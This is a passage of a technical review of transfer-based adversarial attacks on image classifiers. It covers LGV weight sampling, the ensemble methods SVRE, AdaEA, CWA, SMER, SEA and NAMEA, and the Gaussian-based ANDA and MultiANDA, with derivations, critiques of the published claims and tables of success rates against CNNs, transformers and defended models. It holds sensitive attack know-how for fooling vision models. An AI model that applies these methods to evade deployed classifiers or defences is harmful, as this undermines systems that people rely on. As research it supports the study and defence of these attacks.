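| All 40 LGV networks, one per step | 95.4 | 69.3 | 67.8 | 25.3 |

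Adding noise to the surrogate's weights improved transfer, but adding Gaussian noise directly to its pixel gradient did not help at any noise level the researchers tried. Randomness alone therefore does not explain the gains. A small change $e$ to the weights changes the pixel gradient by about $Je$, where $J$ is the matrix of the gradient's derivatives with respect to the weights. Weight noise therefore changes the gradient mainly along directions in which the gradients of networks of this design tend to differ.

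Flatness could explain much more of LGV's gain, but flat weights are not sufficient. The averaged network is in a much flatter region than the original, with a Hessian trace for its training loss of 1,837 instead of 16,258. By itself, it achieved 79% of LGV's total gain on ResNet-50, about half on DenseNet-201 and VGG-19, and about a third on Inception v3. But the individual LGV networks were also flatter than the original, with an average trace of 4,295, and most of them were worse surrogates.

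The averaged network's success could instead come from averaging gradients. Let $\bar w$ be the mean of the $K$ saved sets of weights $w_k$. If they are close together,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L(x;w_k)\approx\nabla_x L(x;\bar w)+J\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k-\bar w)=\nabla_x L(x;\bar w),$$

since the deviations from a mean add up to zero. One network with averaged weights thus has roughly the average gradient of all 40. That would explain why it beats its own members, with no appeal to flatness. The approximation gets worse as the networks move apart, and the full set's large lead on the other architectures suggests that they are well apart.

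That lead is the best evidence that the particular directions of variation matter. Replacing random noise around the averaged network with the real LGV networks added 5 points on ResNet-50, where little room remained, but about 20 on DenseNet-201 and VGG-19. Part of this variation is common to separately trained networks. When the researchers took the deviations from a second LGV run, which had started from a different ResNet-50, and added them to the first run's average, success on DenseNet-201 was 62.2%. Random noise scored 50.0% in that test and the original deviations 69.7%. (MBA's results are harder to fit in here. Its authors found that SWAG did about as well with a separate variance for each weight as with correlations between weights, which are what distinguish one such direction from another.)

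Gubri and colleagues also tested whether the shape of the distribution carries information about the target. They split the LGV weights into independent directions, ranked them by variance, and rebuilt the surrogates from progressively more of these directions. For ResNet targets, a direction's contribution to transfer was nearly proportional to its variance, whereas for Inception targets every direction contributed about equally. The variance of ResNet-50's weights along a direction therefore gives some information about other ResNets but very little about Inception, where LGV works more like a varied ensemble than like a posterior. Transfer to Inception targets was also highest with a learning rate of 0.1, which spreads the networks more widely.

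Explaining transfer across families requires comparing networks by what they do to images, since their weights have nothing in common. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Geometric Inverse Distillation for Enhancing Adversarial Transferability*, do this with Fisher information. Let $p$ be the network's class probabilities on the clean image, $q$ its probabilities after a small perturbation, and $A$ the matrix of derivatives of those probabilities with respect to the pixels. Then

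$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\delta,\qquad F=A^{\top}\operatorname{diag}(p)^{-1}A,$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The leading eigenvectors of $F$ are the perturbations to which the predictions are most sensitive. Wu, Sun and their co-authors prove that these directions must overlap in two networks if the networks behave similarly enough near the image, relative to the gap between the leading eigenvalues of $F$ and the rest. Their attack adds this KL divergence to the usual loss on a single surrogate, with no sampling of weights, and they report better transfer to CNNs, transformers and defended models.

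This gives the shared-features explanation a precise form that doesn't depend on architecture. But the theorem assumes local similarity, which a CNN and a transformer may lack. Even with overlap, the perturbation fools the target only if the two networks' gradients point the same way along the shared directions and the target's response is smooth enough for the perturbation to carry the image across the class boundary.

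## 2021 to 2025: handling disagreement between surrogates

Networks sampled around one set of weights resemble one another. To fool other architectures, an attacker can combine more varied surrogates, but their gradients differ in size and direction, and simply averaging them can fail in two ways.

Take an image with only two pixel values and two surrogates, A and B, whose losses have the gradients

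$$g_A=(8,\,-6),\qquad g_B=(-1,\,2).$$

The average is $(3.5,-2)$, so a sign step of size $\alpha$ moves the first pixel up and the second down. To first order, that raises A's loss by $14\alpha$ and lowers B's by $3\alpha$. A's gradient is larger, so the ensemble's step is the same as the step from A alone. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values makes them equally large, but they mostly cancel, and the average shrinks to $(0.12,\,0.12)$, about a quarter of the size of either normalized gradient. The sign step now moves both pixels up, which raises A's loss by $2\alpha$ and B's by $\alpha$, and it is the only sign step that raises both.

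Gradients of real networks are seldom this opposed, but their directions have little in common. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, measured an average cosine of 0.006 between the gradients of three surrogates. At that value, the gradients of two networks have the same sign at a given pixel only about half the time.

*An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2023) gives the best evidence that plain averaging can reduce transfer. On CIFAR-10, examples made on three small vision transformers fooled a larger one, ViT-B, 38.8% of the time. Adding a CNN, ResNet-18, to the surrogates cut this to 21.2%. Some loss is natural when the target is a transformer, but the same addition would lower the gain by only 4% in the earlier example with shared and private gradients, where all gradients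 are equally long. ResNet-18's gradient therefore probably dominated the average.

### Correcting each surrogate towards the average

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, adapted a technique for training networks on small, noisy batches of data. Their attack, SVRE, treats each surrogate as one such batch. At every step it computes the ensemble's gradient $\bar g_t$ at the current image $x_t$, then makes $M$ trial steps from there. Each trial step picks one surrogate $k$ at random and uses

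$$\tilde g_m=\nabla L_k(\tilde x_m)-\big(\nabla L_k(x_t)-\bar g_t\big),$$

$$\tilde G_{m+1}=\tilde G_m+\tilde g_m,\qquad \tilde x_{m+1}=\text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\tilde x_m+\beta\cdot\text{sign}(\tilde G_{m+1})\},$$

starting from $\tilde x_0=x_t$ and $\tilde G_0=0$. The attack then discards the trial image, adds $\tilde G_M$ to its momentum and takes one real step from $x_t$.

The bracket is the amount by which surrogate $k$ departs from the ensemble at $x_t$. If it departs in the same way at the trial point, subtracting the bracket removes the peculiarity and leaves something close to the ensemble's gradient there, for the price of one network. When the surrogates' losses are averaged, the corrected gradient is also right on average over the random choice of $k$. (With averaged logits, which Xiong's group used, this is only approximate.)

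But the correction reduces noise only if a network's gradient changes little between $x_t$ and the trial point. Xiong's group made 16 trial steps of 1.6 within a budget of 16, enough to move a pixel from its original value to the limit. Yang's group found that the ensemble gradients at two successive steps, also 1.6 apart, had an average cosine of about 0.002, even with the same three surrogates at both. If single networks behave similarly, the old gradient is almost unrelated to the new one, and subtracting it adds noise. SVRE may then succeed for a simpler reason. It sums gradients from 16 points spread out ahead of the current image, much as the noise-averaging attacks sum gradients from random points around it.

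SVRE's gains were large where the baseline was weak. With three CNNs as surrogates, a fourth as the target and $\epsilon=16$, SVRE raised average success from 62.8% to 79.0% for I-FGSM and from 84.1% to 93.6% for MI-FGSM. When the attack already combined random resizing, blurred gradients and rescaled copies, SVRE added only 1.3 points to 97.1%. Against three networks with ensemble adversarial training, MI-FGSM with four undefended surrogates scored 44.0% with plain averaging and 54.2% with SVRE.

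With four surrogates, each SVRE step takes 36 gradients, four for the ensemble and two for each of the 16 trial steps. Plain averaging takes four. Xiong's group tested whether the extra computation explained the gain by giving plain averaging up to 360 gradients, as many as SVRE uses in ten steps. Plain averaging's success on the defended networks fell as the number of gradients rose. However, the group used the extra gradients to take more steps, which seldom helps an attack transfer. Computing them at random points near the image would have been a harder test.

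### Reweighting surrogates and freezing disputed pixels

SVRE counts every surrogate equally. AdaEA, the attack that Chen, Yin and their co-authors proposed, gives more weight to surrogates whose gradients also work on the others. For each surrogate $i$, it tries the step $x_t+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}(g_i)$ and records the loss $s_{k,i}$ that this causes on every network $k$. The weights are

$$\rho_i=\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{k\ne i}\frac{s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}},\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\rho_i}}{\sum_j e^{\rho_j}}.$$

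The ratio is 1 when surrogate $i$'s step raises network $k$'s loss to the same level as $k$'s own step does. The group set $\beta$ to 10, which turns small differences in the ratio into large differences in weight. With two surrogates and ratios of 0.9 and 0.7, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, which is almost the same as dropping the second network.

AdaEA then compares the surrogates' gradients at each pixel. Each surrogate's gradient there is a vector of three values, one per colour channel, and AdaEA averages the cosines between these vectors over all pairs of surrogates. Where the average is $-0.3$ or lower, it sets the gradient to zero, so the pixel does not change at that step.

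This threshold means different things for different ensembles. For $N$ vectors of length 1 with an average pairwise cosine of $\bar c$, the squared length of their sum is $N+N(N-1)\bar c$. That cannot be negative, so $\bar c$ cannot fall below $-1/(N-1)$, which is $-1/3$ for four surrogates. The filter then acts only where the four vectors cancel almost completely. If their directions were random, it would freeze about 3.5% of pixels with four surrogates, compared with 35% with two. The group tuned the threshold on two surrogates and used it with four. (The three colours of a gradient tend to rise and fall together, which would make both shares larger.)

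The main tests used two CNNs (ResNet-18 and Inception v3) and two small transformers (ViT-T and DeiT-T) as surrogates, and four CNNs and four transformers as targets. The attacks used 20 steps of I-FGSM with $\epsilon=8$.

| Data set | Plain averaging (%) | SVRE (%) | AdaEA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26.6 | 29.4 | 45.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.8 | 66.2 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet | 46.4 | 46.4 | 49.4 |

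On ImageNet, nearly all of the gain came on transformers. Success rose from 39.9% to 46.1% on ViT-B, but only from 52.9% to 53.1% on ResNet-50. AdaEA also largely prevented the damage from adding ResNet-18 to three transformer surrogates on CIFAR-10. Success on ViT-B fell from 45.9% to 44.5% instead of almost halving, and average success on three CNNs rose from 36.5% to 49.7%.

The gains from the weights and the filter seem to overlap heavily. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging scored 27.3%. Reweighting alone raised this to 39.8%, the filter alone to 42.4%, and the two together to 44.8%. The filter's large gain is surprising, since it freezes pixels whose gradients had nearly cancelled anyway.

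SVRE did poorly in these tests partly because Chen, Yin and colleagues gave it only four trial steps. They called this the default, but Xiong's default was four per surrogate, or 16 in total. The comparison with plain averaging matched the number of steps but not the amount of computation. By the published formulas, AdaEA needs eight gradients per step with four surrogates, plus 16 forward passes to test the trial steps.

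### Looking for a maximum that the surrogates share

The common weakness attack, or CWA, starts from where an example ought to end up. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, considered the nearest maximum $p_i$ of each network's loss. The slope there is zero, so with $H_i$ the matrix of second derivatives,

$$L_i(x)\approx L_i(p_i)+\tfrac12\,(x-p_i)^{\top}H_i\,(x-p_i).$$

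The last term is negative or zero. It is the loss the attacker gives up on network $i$ by compromising between networks, and its size is at most $\tfrac12\|H_i\|\,\|x-p_i\|^2$. A good example should therefore be close to each surrogate's maximum, in a region where the losses curve little. This argument requires the slope to be zero at each maximum, but attacks often push pixels to the edge of the budget, where it need not be.

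CWA looks for flat regions of the ensemble's loss $\bar L$. It first steps backwards to $x_t-r\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla\bar L)$, then moves forward using gradients from there. To first order, those are the gradients of $\bar L-r\,\|\nabla\bar L\|_1$, so the backward step penalises slope, as PGN does.

Closeness is harder, because the attacker does not know the points $p_i$. In the quadratic approximation, $g_i=H_i(x-p_i)$, so a small gradient means a nearby maximum unless the loss is very flat. Where the surrogates' gradients sum to zero,

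$$0=\Big\|\sum_i g_i\Big\|^2=\sum_i\|g_i\|^2+2\sum_{i<j}g_i\cdot g_j .$$

At such a point, the gradients can be small only if their dot products are not very negative, so raising the dot products brings the example closer to every maximum. The theorem in the paper's main text bounds the average squared distance by a negative multiple of the dot products, without stating that the example must be at such a point. The theorem cannot hold everywhere, because the bound would be negative where the gradients agree.

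CWA raises the dot products without computing second derivatives, by stepping along one surrogate after another. Suppose there are two. After a small step $\beta g_1$, the second surrogate's gradient is about $g_2+\beta H_2g_1$. Averaged over the two possible orders, the sum of the gradients used is

$$g_1+g_2+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,(H_2g_1+H_1g_2)=g_1+g_2+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2).$$

The extra term pulls the attack towards points where the surrogates agree, without adding computation. After passing through all $N$ surrogates, the attack moves $x_t$ in the direction of the total displacement. The full version scales each gradient to a standard size, so that no network dominates, and adds momentum both between surrogates and between steps.

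Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested CWA on 31 target models, including CNNs, transformers and defended networks. They reported a 30% advantage over MI-FGSM with averaged logits on the strongest defences, but did not give a gradient count with this figure. CWA computes two gradients per surrogate at each step, one in the backward step and one in the forward pass, which is twice as many as plain averaging.

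### One surrogate at a time

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*, objected that SVRE and AdaEA both suppress the differences between surrogates, which may be what an attack needs to reach another architecture. Their method, SMER, lets each surrogate act alone. Within every step it makes a series of trial steps, each on one surrogate, in a random order that uses every surrogate once before repeating any:

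$$\tilde g_{m+1}=\tilde\mu\,\tilde g_m+\frac{\nabla L(w_kf_k(\tilde x_m),y)}{\|\nabla L(w_kf_k(\tilde x_m),y)\|_1},\qquad \tilde x_{m+1}=\text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\tilde x_m+\beta\cdot\text{sign}(\tilde g_{m+1})\}.$$

Here $f_k$ gives the logits of the chosen surrogate and $w_k$ is its learned weight. As in SVRE, the attack then returns to $x_t$ and takes one real step using the accumulated gradient. Tang's group calls the weight learning reinforcement learning, but the attack adjusts the weights by gradient descent after each trial gradient to increase the loss of the weighted ensemble.

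SMER multiplies each surrogate's logits by $w_k$, but then divides the resulting gradient by its own size, so every surrogate contributes equally to the sum. AdaEA's weights, by contrast, make some surrogates count for more than others. In SMER, the weight only changes how sharply the softmax separates the classes, and so which wrong answers the gradient favours. Most of SMER's effect probably comes from making the gradients equal in size and using the surrogates in turn. Using them in turn also favours agreement between surrogates, as in CWA.

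With four CNN surrogates and MI-FGSM, Tang's group reported average success of 62.1% for SMER on the three networks with ensemble adversarial training, against 54.2% for SVRE, 44.0% for plain averaging and 37.0% for AdaEA. The comparison did not equalise computation. The scores for plain averaging and SVRE are Xiong's published figures, rounded, so plain averaging used 40 gradients in all. SMER needs one gradient for each trial step, or 160 over ten steps with 16 trial steps each, and it also passes each trial image through all the surrogates to update the weights.

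Combining new runs with published figures may also make some scores incomparable. Against a defence that reduces the number of colour levels, AdaEA scored 69.8% and plain averaging 39.7%, although AdaEA did worse than plain averaging on the adversarially trained networks. The newer tests may have used a weaker version of that defence. If so, SMER's score of 83.2% against it is not comparable with the older figures either.

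### Changing the surrogates at every step

The Selective Ensemble Attack (SEA) from Yang's group keeps the plain average of logits and changes only which networks are in it. At each step, it draws $m$ surrogates at random from a pool of $s$. Momentum accumulates the gradients across steps, so networks drawn at different steps are also averaged together, as in the attacks that drew a new ghost network or a new sample of weights at each step.

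With MI-FGSM and $\epsilon=16$, SEA used two of four surrogates per step and succeeded 44.4% of the time on average across eight targets. Using all four at every step succeeded 45.2% of the time. SEA took 3.1 minutes and 11.2 GB of memory to make 1,000 examples, compared with 5.4 minutes and 18.4 GB for all four. Using three fixed surrogates succeeded only 40.6% of the time, although it required more gradients than SEA.

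Using fewer surrogates per step to save computation reduces success more for some other base attacks. Going from four surrogates to two lowered success from 64.8% to 58.7% with random resizing and from 84.0% to 80.8% with PGN.

The benefit of SEA is much clearer with a larger pool of surrogates. In this test, Yang's group compared SEA with plain averaging at equal computation, with both methods using four surrogates per step and ten steps of MI-FGSM.

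| Surrogates used, from a pool of 20 CNNs | Gradients | ViT-B (%) | Swin-B (%) | Average of eight targets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same four at every step | 40 | 54.7 | 52.0 | 72.6 |
| Four random ones at every step | 40 | 77.3 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| All 20 at every step | 200 | 85.5 | 87.4 | 93.2 |

Any given network is missing from all $T$ steps with probability $(1-m/s)^T$, so the expected number of different networks used is

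$$s\Big[1-\Big(1-\frac{m}{s}\Big)^T\Big]=20\,(1-0.8^{10})\approx 17.9 .$$

The first two rows use the same number of gradients, so the 16-point gain comes from using about 18 networks instead of four. But the attacker needs access to all 20 trained networks, and must either keep them in memory or spend time loading them. As the pool grew from 4 to 40 networks, success rose steeply up to about 20 and slowly after that.

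Learning which surrogates to select did not improve on random choice. With two surrogates per step from the same pool, the learned method scored 83.0%, compared with 83.5% for random choice with repeats and 85.5% for random choice without repeats.

Yang's group also reports that SEA beats SVRE, AdaEA, SMER and CWA, but in that comparison SEA could draw on 20 surrogates while the others had four. A separate test in their supplement uses the same four surrogates for every method. The table adds plain averaging with two of the older image transformations. The gradient counts follow from the published update rules, with 16 trial steps for SVRE and SMER.

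| Attack on all four surrogates | Gradients per step | Minutes for 1,000 examples | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging with momentum | 4 | 5.4 | 45.2 |
| AdaEA with momentum | 8, plus forward passes | 53.2 | 45.8 |
| CWA with momentum | 8 | 11.5 | 46.5 |
| SMER with momentum | 16, plus forward passes | 100.3 | 56.0 |
| SVRE with momentum | 36 | 46.4 | 56.4 |
| Plain averaging with random resizing | 4 | 5.5 | 64.8 |
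| Plain averaging with five rescaled copies | 20 | 27.3 | 69.4 |

SVRE and SMER improve on plain averaging by about 11 points. Randomly resizing the image adds almost 20 points with the same four gradients per step, and using five rescaled copies adds even more while taking less time than SVRE. On these figures, an attacker with a fixed amount of computation would do better to vary the image than to refine how the gradients are combined. The two approaches can also work together. With blurred gradients, SVRE reached 69.9%, compared with 57.9% for plain averaging.

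### Using what each network ignores

In their survey, Wang and colleagues found that the results of ensemble attacks varied most on transformers. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, tried to attack transformers by using parts of the image to which a surrogate gives little weight. They reasoned that CNNs and transformers rely on different regions. When they covered the regions most important to ResNet-18's predictions, the accuracy of other CNNs fell by up to 30%, but that of transformers fell by less than 10%.

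"Attention" here means a heatmap of the regions behind a network's answer, not the attention operation inside a transformer. Let $A^c$ be the $c$-th feature map in a late layer and $z_y$ the logit of the correct class. The heatmap is

$$\mathcal{M}=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_c a_cA^c\Big),\qquad a_c\propto\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_y}{\partial A^c_{ij}},$$

so it is high wherever features that support the correct class are active.

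The attack, NAMEA, runs two series of 16 trial steps at each real step, with one randomly chosen surrogate per trial step. The first series is ordinary. In the second, the attack computes the surrogate's heatmap, replaces every region where it reaches 0.6 with random noise, and takes the gradient on the masked image. It also rescales these gradients inside the network, strengthening the middle layers of CNNs and weakening the channels of transformers that have small gradients. The real step then follows

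$$g_{t+1}=g_{\text{whole}}+B\odot g_{\text{masked}},$$

where $B$ is 1 outside the masked regions and 0 inside them, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. In the version without momentum, only the last gradient of each series enters this sum. The other trial steps serve to move the two images to the points where the attack computes those last gradients.

Zou's group used the same four surrogates as AdaEA (two CNNs and two small transformers), with $\epsilon=8$ and ten steps on ImageNet. The table gives average attack success on nine transformers and eight CNNs.

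| Base attack | Targets | Plain averaging (%) | SMER (%) | NAMEA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Transformers | 20.3 | 32.6 | 46.7 |
| I-FGSM | CNNs | 27.6 | 38.7 | 51.0 |
| MI-FGSM | Transformers | 39.3 | 48.4 | 58.7 |
| MI-FGSM | CNNs | 46.3 | 54.3 | 63.2 |
| MI-FGSM with random resizing | Transformers | 50.0 | 72.1 | 77.5 |
| MI-FGSM with random resizing | CNNs | 63.5 | 78.5 | 83.7 |

NAMEA took 0.91 seconds per example, compared with 0.70 for SMER and 0.03 for plain averaging. It computes 32 gradients per step and also makes 16 heatmaps, while plain averaging computes four gradients. In the main comparison, NAMEA therefore ran for about thirty times as long as plain averaging.

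The group checked whether the gain came merely from processing two versions of the image. They gave SMER two randomly shuffled and rotated copies at each trial step, and also replaced NAMEA's masking with such a transformation. NAMEA did better than both. Masking the regions outside the heatmap, or all but a random patch, also worked less well than masking the heatmap. So the choice of region to mask does seem to matter, although no test gave plain averaging the same amount of computation.

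Another result fits less well with the claim that CNNs and transformers each cover regions the other neglects. The researchers paired each network with a surrogate from the same family, from the other family or chosen at random to handle the masked image, and average success hardly changed. They attributed this to the random order of the trial steps, which exposes the attack to every surrogate's neglected regions whatever the pairing.

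## 2022 to 2024: fitting a Gaussian to the steps of an attack

The ensemble attacks all return one perturbation per image. *Strong Transferable Adversarial Attacks via Ensembled Asymptotically Normal Distribution Learning* (Fang and colleagues, first posted in 2022 and published in 2024) presents two attacks designed to learn a distribution of perturbations from a single surrogate. ANDA (asymptotically normal distribution attack) fits a Gaussian to the gradients that an iterative attack computes at its steps. MultiANDA runs ANDA several times and combines the results. Both need only the surrogate, whereas NATTACK learns its Gaussian from the target's scores.

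Both attacks beat VMI-FGSM in most of the published tests, often by a wide margin. They are also well suited to testing whether distributions are useful, because the same run can output either one example built from the Gaussian's mean or many examples drawn from it.

### The borrowed theory

The theory comes from research on training networks. When stochastic gradient descent gets near a minimum and keeps a small, constant learning rate, the weights jitter around the minimum because each random batch of data pushes them a slightly different way. Fang and colleagues rely on a 2017 analysis by Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, who showed that under certain assumptions the distribution of the jittering weights settles into a fixed Gaussian, which can approximate the posterior over the weights. SWAG, the method that MBA uses to sample surrogates, is based on the same idea. Wilson and Izmailov later found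 that combining SWAG runs from several random starts works better than a single run. ANDA applies these ideas to attacks, replacing the weights with the pixels of the perturbation and the random batches with shifted copies of the image.

A one-dimensional case shows what the theory predicts. Let the loss near a peak be $-\tfrac12 hx^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the peak and $h$ the curvature, and let each gradient carry independent noise $\xi_t$ with variance $s^2$. A gradient step of size $\alpha$ gives

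$$x_{t+1}=(1-\alpha h)\,x_t+\alpha\,\xi_t .$$

The variance $v$ of $x$ stops changing when $v=(1-\alpha h)^2v+\alpha^2s^2$, so

$$v=\frac{\alpha s^2}{h(2-\alpha h)}\approx\frac{\alpha s^2}{2h}.$$

The jitter is wide where the loss is flat and narrow where it curves sharply. An entropy term produces the distribution $p^*\propto e^{\ell/\lambda}$, whose variance here is $\lambda/h$. This equals the variance of the jitter when $\lambda=\alpha s^2/2$. The attacker sets the width by choosing the step size and the noise. The prior and the training data determine how wide a posterior over a network's weights should be, but nothing comparable determines the width for a perturbation, so "posterior" is a loose term here.

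The theory also assumes that the process has run long enough for its starting point to no longer matter. The starting distance is multiplied by $1-\alpha h$ at each step, so if $\alpha h$ is 0.1, 35% of it remains after the ten steps of a typical attack. The attack also takes sign steps of $\epsilon/T$, so a pixel whose gradient keeps its sign moves steadily outward rather than fluctuating around a peak.

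Fang's group argued that neither the sign function nor the clipping spoils the Gaussian shape. As evidence, they ran 300 steps of an attack with random shifts on each of three ImageNet photographs, then used t-SNE to plot the high-dimensional gradients in two dimensions. The plotted clouds looked roughly Gaussian. The gradients from the first ten steps lay close together, which the group took as a sign that the attack is near its optimum almost from the start. But t-SNE is designed to keep neighbours together and can badly distort shapes and densities, so it is a poor test of whether the gradients are Gaussian.

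More fundamentally, the theory describes the positions $x_t$, but ANDA fits its Gaussian to the gradients. If the attack were jittering around a peak, the mean gradient would shrink towards zero and its sign would be useless as a direction. ANDA works because its mean gradient still points uphill, which suggests that the attack is still climbing or pressing against the edge of the budget. The spread also differs. In the example, the variance of the gradients is $h^2v+s^2\approx s^2(1+\alpha h/2)$, which is largest in sharply curved directions, whereas the positions vary most in flat ones. The fitted Gaussian still validly summarizes the gradients along the path, but the theory doesn't show that it describes the peak.

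### ANDA step by step

The usual settings are a budget of 16, ten steps of 1.6 and $n=25$ shifted copies per step. Write $\tau_i$ for the $i$-th shift. At each step from $t=0$ to $T-1$, ANDA computes one gradient per copy,

$$g_{t,i}=\nabla_x L\big(f(\tau_i(x_t)),\,y\big),\qquad i=1,\dots,n,$$

updates the mean of all the gradients so far, and steps along its sign:

$$\bar g_{t+1}=\frac{tn\,\bar g_t+\sum_i g_{t,i}}{(t+1)\,n},\qquad x_{t+1}=\text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}(\bar g_{t+1})\}.$$

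It also stores each deviation $g_{t,i}-\bar g_{t+1}$ as a column of a matrix $D$. After ten steps $D$ has 250 columns, and the estimated covariance is

$$\Sigma=\frac{DD^{\top}}{nT-1}.$$

The user then has a choice. The single-example output is simply the last image, $x_T$. The sampled output goes back to the image before the last step and replaces that step with random ones:

$$z_m\sim\mathcal N(\bar g_T,\Sigma),\qquad x_{\text{adv}}^{(m)}=\text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_{T-1}+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}(z_m)\}.$$

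In the main paper, Fang and colleagues present random shifts as the source of the noise that the theory requires. In the supplement, however, they define a fixed grid of five horizontal by five vertical shifts and call the operation deterministic. The shifts in each direction are $-0.3$, $-0.15$, 0, 0.15 and 0.3, on a scale whose upper limit is 2. If a shift of 2 moves the picture entirely out of the frame, as the limit suggests, the nonzero shifts are about 22 and 45 pixels on an image 299 pixels wide. Every step uses the same 25 shifts, so two runs from the same image should give the same $x_T$, and $\Sigma$ measures how the gradient varies across shifts and steps, not random noise.

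ANDA's single-example version closely resembles MI-FGSM. It steps along the sign of its mean gradient, which is also the sign of the sum of all its gradients. MI-FGSM with a decay factor of 1 does the same, except that it first divides each step's gradient by its size. It would produce ANDA's single example if it skipped that division and averaged the gradients from 25 shifted copies at each step.

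Skipping the division gives later steps more influence. Each gradient contains a factor of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the surrogate gives the correct class. This factor is 0.01 when $p$ is 99% and close to 1 once the attack has fooled the surrogate. Other things being equal, gradients after that point can count up to a hundred times as much in ANDA's mean as the early ones, whereas MI-FGSM counts every step the same.

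TIM also averages over shifts, but it approximates the average by blurring the gradient, which relies on the shifts being small. ANDA uses more computation to calculate the real gradients, so it can use much larger shifts.

The single-example output $x_T$ does not depend on $D$ or $\Sigma$. Fang's group used this output for all comparisons with other attacks unless they stated otherwise, so the main results concern the mean of the Gaussian and not its spread.

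### What the samples have in common

A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. A covariance built from 250 columns has rank at most 250, so the Gaussian has no width at all in the remaining 267,953 directions. Drawing from it does not even require the full matrix, because

$$z=\bar g_T+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT-1}}\,D\,r,\qquad r\sim\mathcal N(0,I_{250}),$$

has exactly the right mean and covariance. Each draw is the mean gradient plus a random blend of deviations that the attack has already seen. (Since ANDA measures each deviation from the running mean at the time and not from the final one, it also underestimates the variation between steps. If the steps' average gradients varied independently, the shortfall would be about a fifth.)

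The sampled images differ even less than this suggests. They all start from the same $x_{T-1}$ and differ only in a step of $+1.6$ or $-1.6$ at each pixel. Any two therefore differ by at most 3.2 at each pixel, one tenth of the range of 32 that the budget allows (from $-16$ to $16$).

To put a number on their similarity, suppose the nine common steps have changed the pixels by a root mean square of 8, only half the budget, and suppose the last step is a coin flip at every pixel, which is about as varied as it could reasonably be. The expected cosine between two samples' perturbations is then

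$$\frac{8^2}{8^2+1.6^2}\approx 0.96 .$$

With a common part of 14.4, the maximum for nine steps, it is 0.99. ANDA can draw an unlimited number of perturbations for an image, but they are all minor variants of one perturbation.

Fang and colleagues aim to maximise the expected loss over a distribution of perturbations, a problem that a single worst-case perturbation always solves. ANDA measures $\Sigma$ but does not optimise it, so the method does not show whether the spread raises the expected loss.

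### Five runs from almost the same place

MultiANDA starts $K=5$ runs of ANDA, each from the image plus uniform noise of at most 0.5 per pixel. Each run $k$ gives a penultimate image $x^{(k)}_{T-1}$ and a mean gradient $\bar g^{(k)}_T$. The attack averages both and takes the last step from there:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=\text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{\frac1K\sum_k x^{(k)}_{T-1}+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}\Big(\frac1K\sum_k\bar g^{(k)}_T\Big)\Big\}.$$

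The stated reason for combining five runs is that each run's Gaussian sits on a different peak of the loss, so together they cover more of the posterior than one. In the work on network weights, different random starts do give very different networks. Here the starts are at most half a brightness level from the image, and a single attack step is three times as large. Small differences between runs may well grow, though, because Yang's group found that gradients of an ensemble at points 1.6 apart were almost unrelated. Even so, runs that drift apart may still be on the same peak. Showing that they reach separate peaks would require measuring how far apart they end and whether the loss dips on the straight line between them. Fang's group reported that success rises with the number of runs, but reported no such measurements.

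MultiANDA averages the results of its runs, which is hard to reconcile with the runs ending on separate peaks. The average of points on different peaks lies between them, possibly in a valley. If the averaged image is a better attack than its components, the runs more likely end on one broad peak, and averaging reduces their individual errors.

MultiANDA's lead over ANDA is very unlikely to come from larger perturbations, a trivial explanation that is hard to rule out for many other attacks. MultiANDA averages the perturbations from several runs, and the length of the result is never more than their average length. Where the runs push a pixel in different directions, the averaged pixel moves less.

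For the sampled output, MultiANDA draws one $z$ from each of the five Gaussians and averages the five draws. Fang and colleagues describe the result as sampling from a mixture of Gaussians, but the average of independent Gaussian draws is itself Gaussian:

$$\frac1K\sum_k z^{(k)}\sim\mathcal N\Big(\frac1K\sum_k\bar g^{(k)}_T,\;\frac1{K^2}\sum_k\Sigma_k\Big).$$

To sample from a mixture, the attack would pick one run at random and draw from that run's Gaussian alone. For two Gaussians of standard deviation 1, centred at $-3$ and 3, the mixture has two humps and very little probability near 0. Averaging one draw from each Gaussian instead gives a single hump centred at 0, with a standard deviation of 0.71, so both solutions are lost. With five runs whose covariances are similar, averaging cuts the variance to a fifth of that of a single ANDA run. The group attributed MultiANDA's better results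 to the greater diversity of samples from a mixture, but the published algorithm makes the draws less diverse.

### Results from four surrogates

Fang and colleagues made examples from 1,000 ImageNet photographs on each of four CNNs. They tested them on the CNNs not used as the surrogate, on seven defences and, for three of the surrogates, on four vision transformers. The defences were three networks with ensemble adversarial training, two methods that clean the image before classification, randomized smoothing (which takes a vote over noisy copies of the image) and an entry from the 2017 competition. The table averages the full results in the supplement. (The main paper prints averages for five of the defences, but those for ANDA and MultiANDA do not match their own rows. One is 3.7%, for a row whose lowest figure is 10.8%.)

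| Surrogate | Targets | VMI-FGSM (%) | ANDA (%) | MultiANDA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Six CNNs | 79.8 | 95.2 | 95.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Seven defences | 38.7 | 58.7 | 66.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Four transformers | 28.0 | 41.1 | 43.2 |
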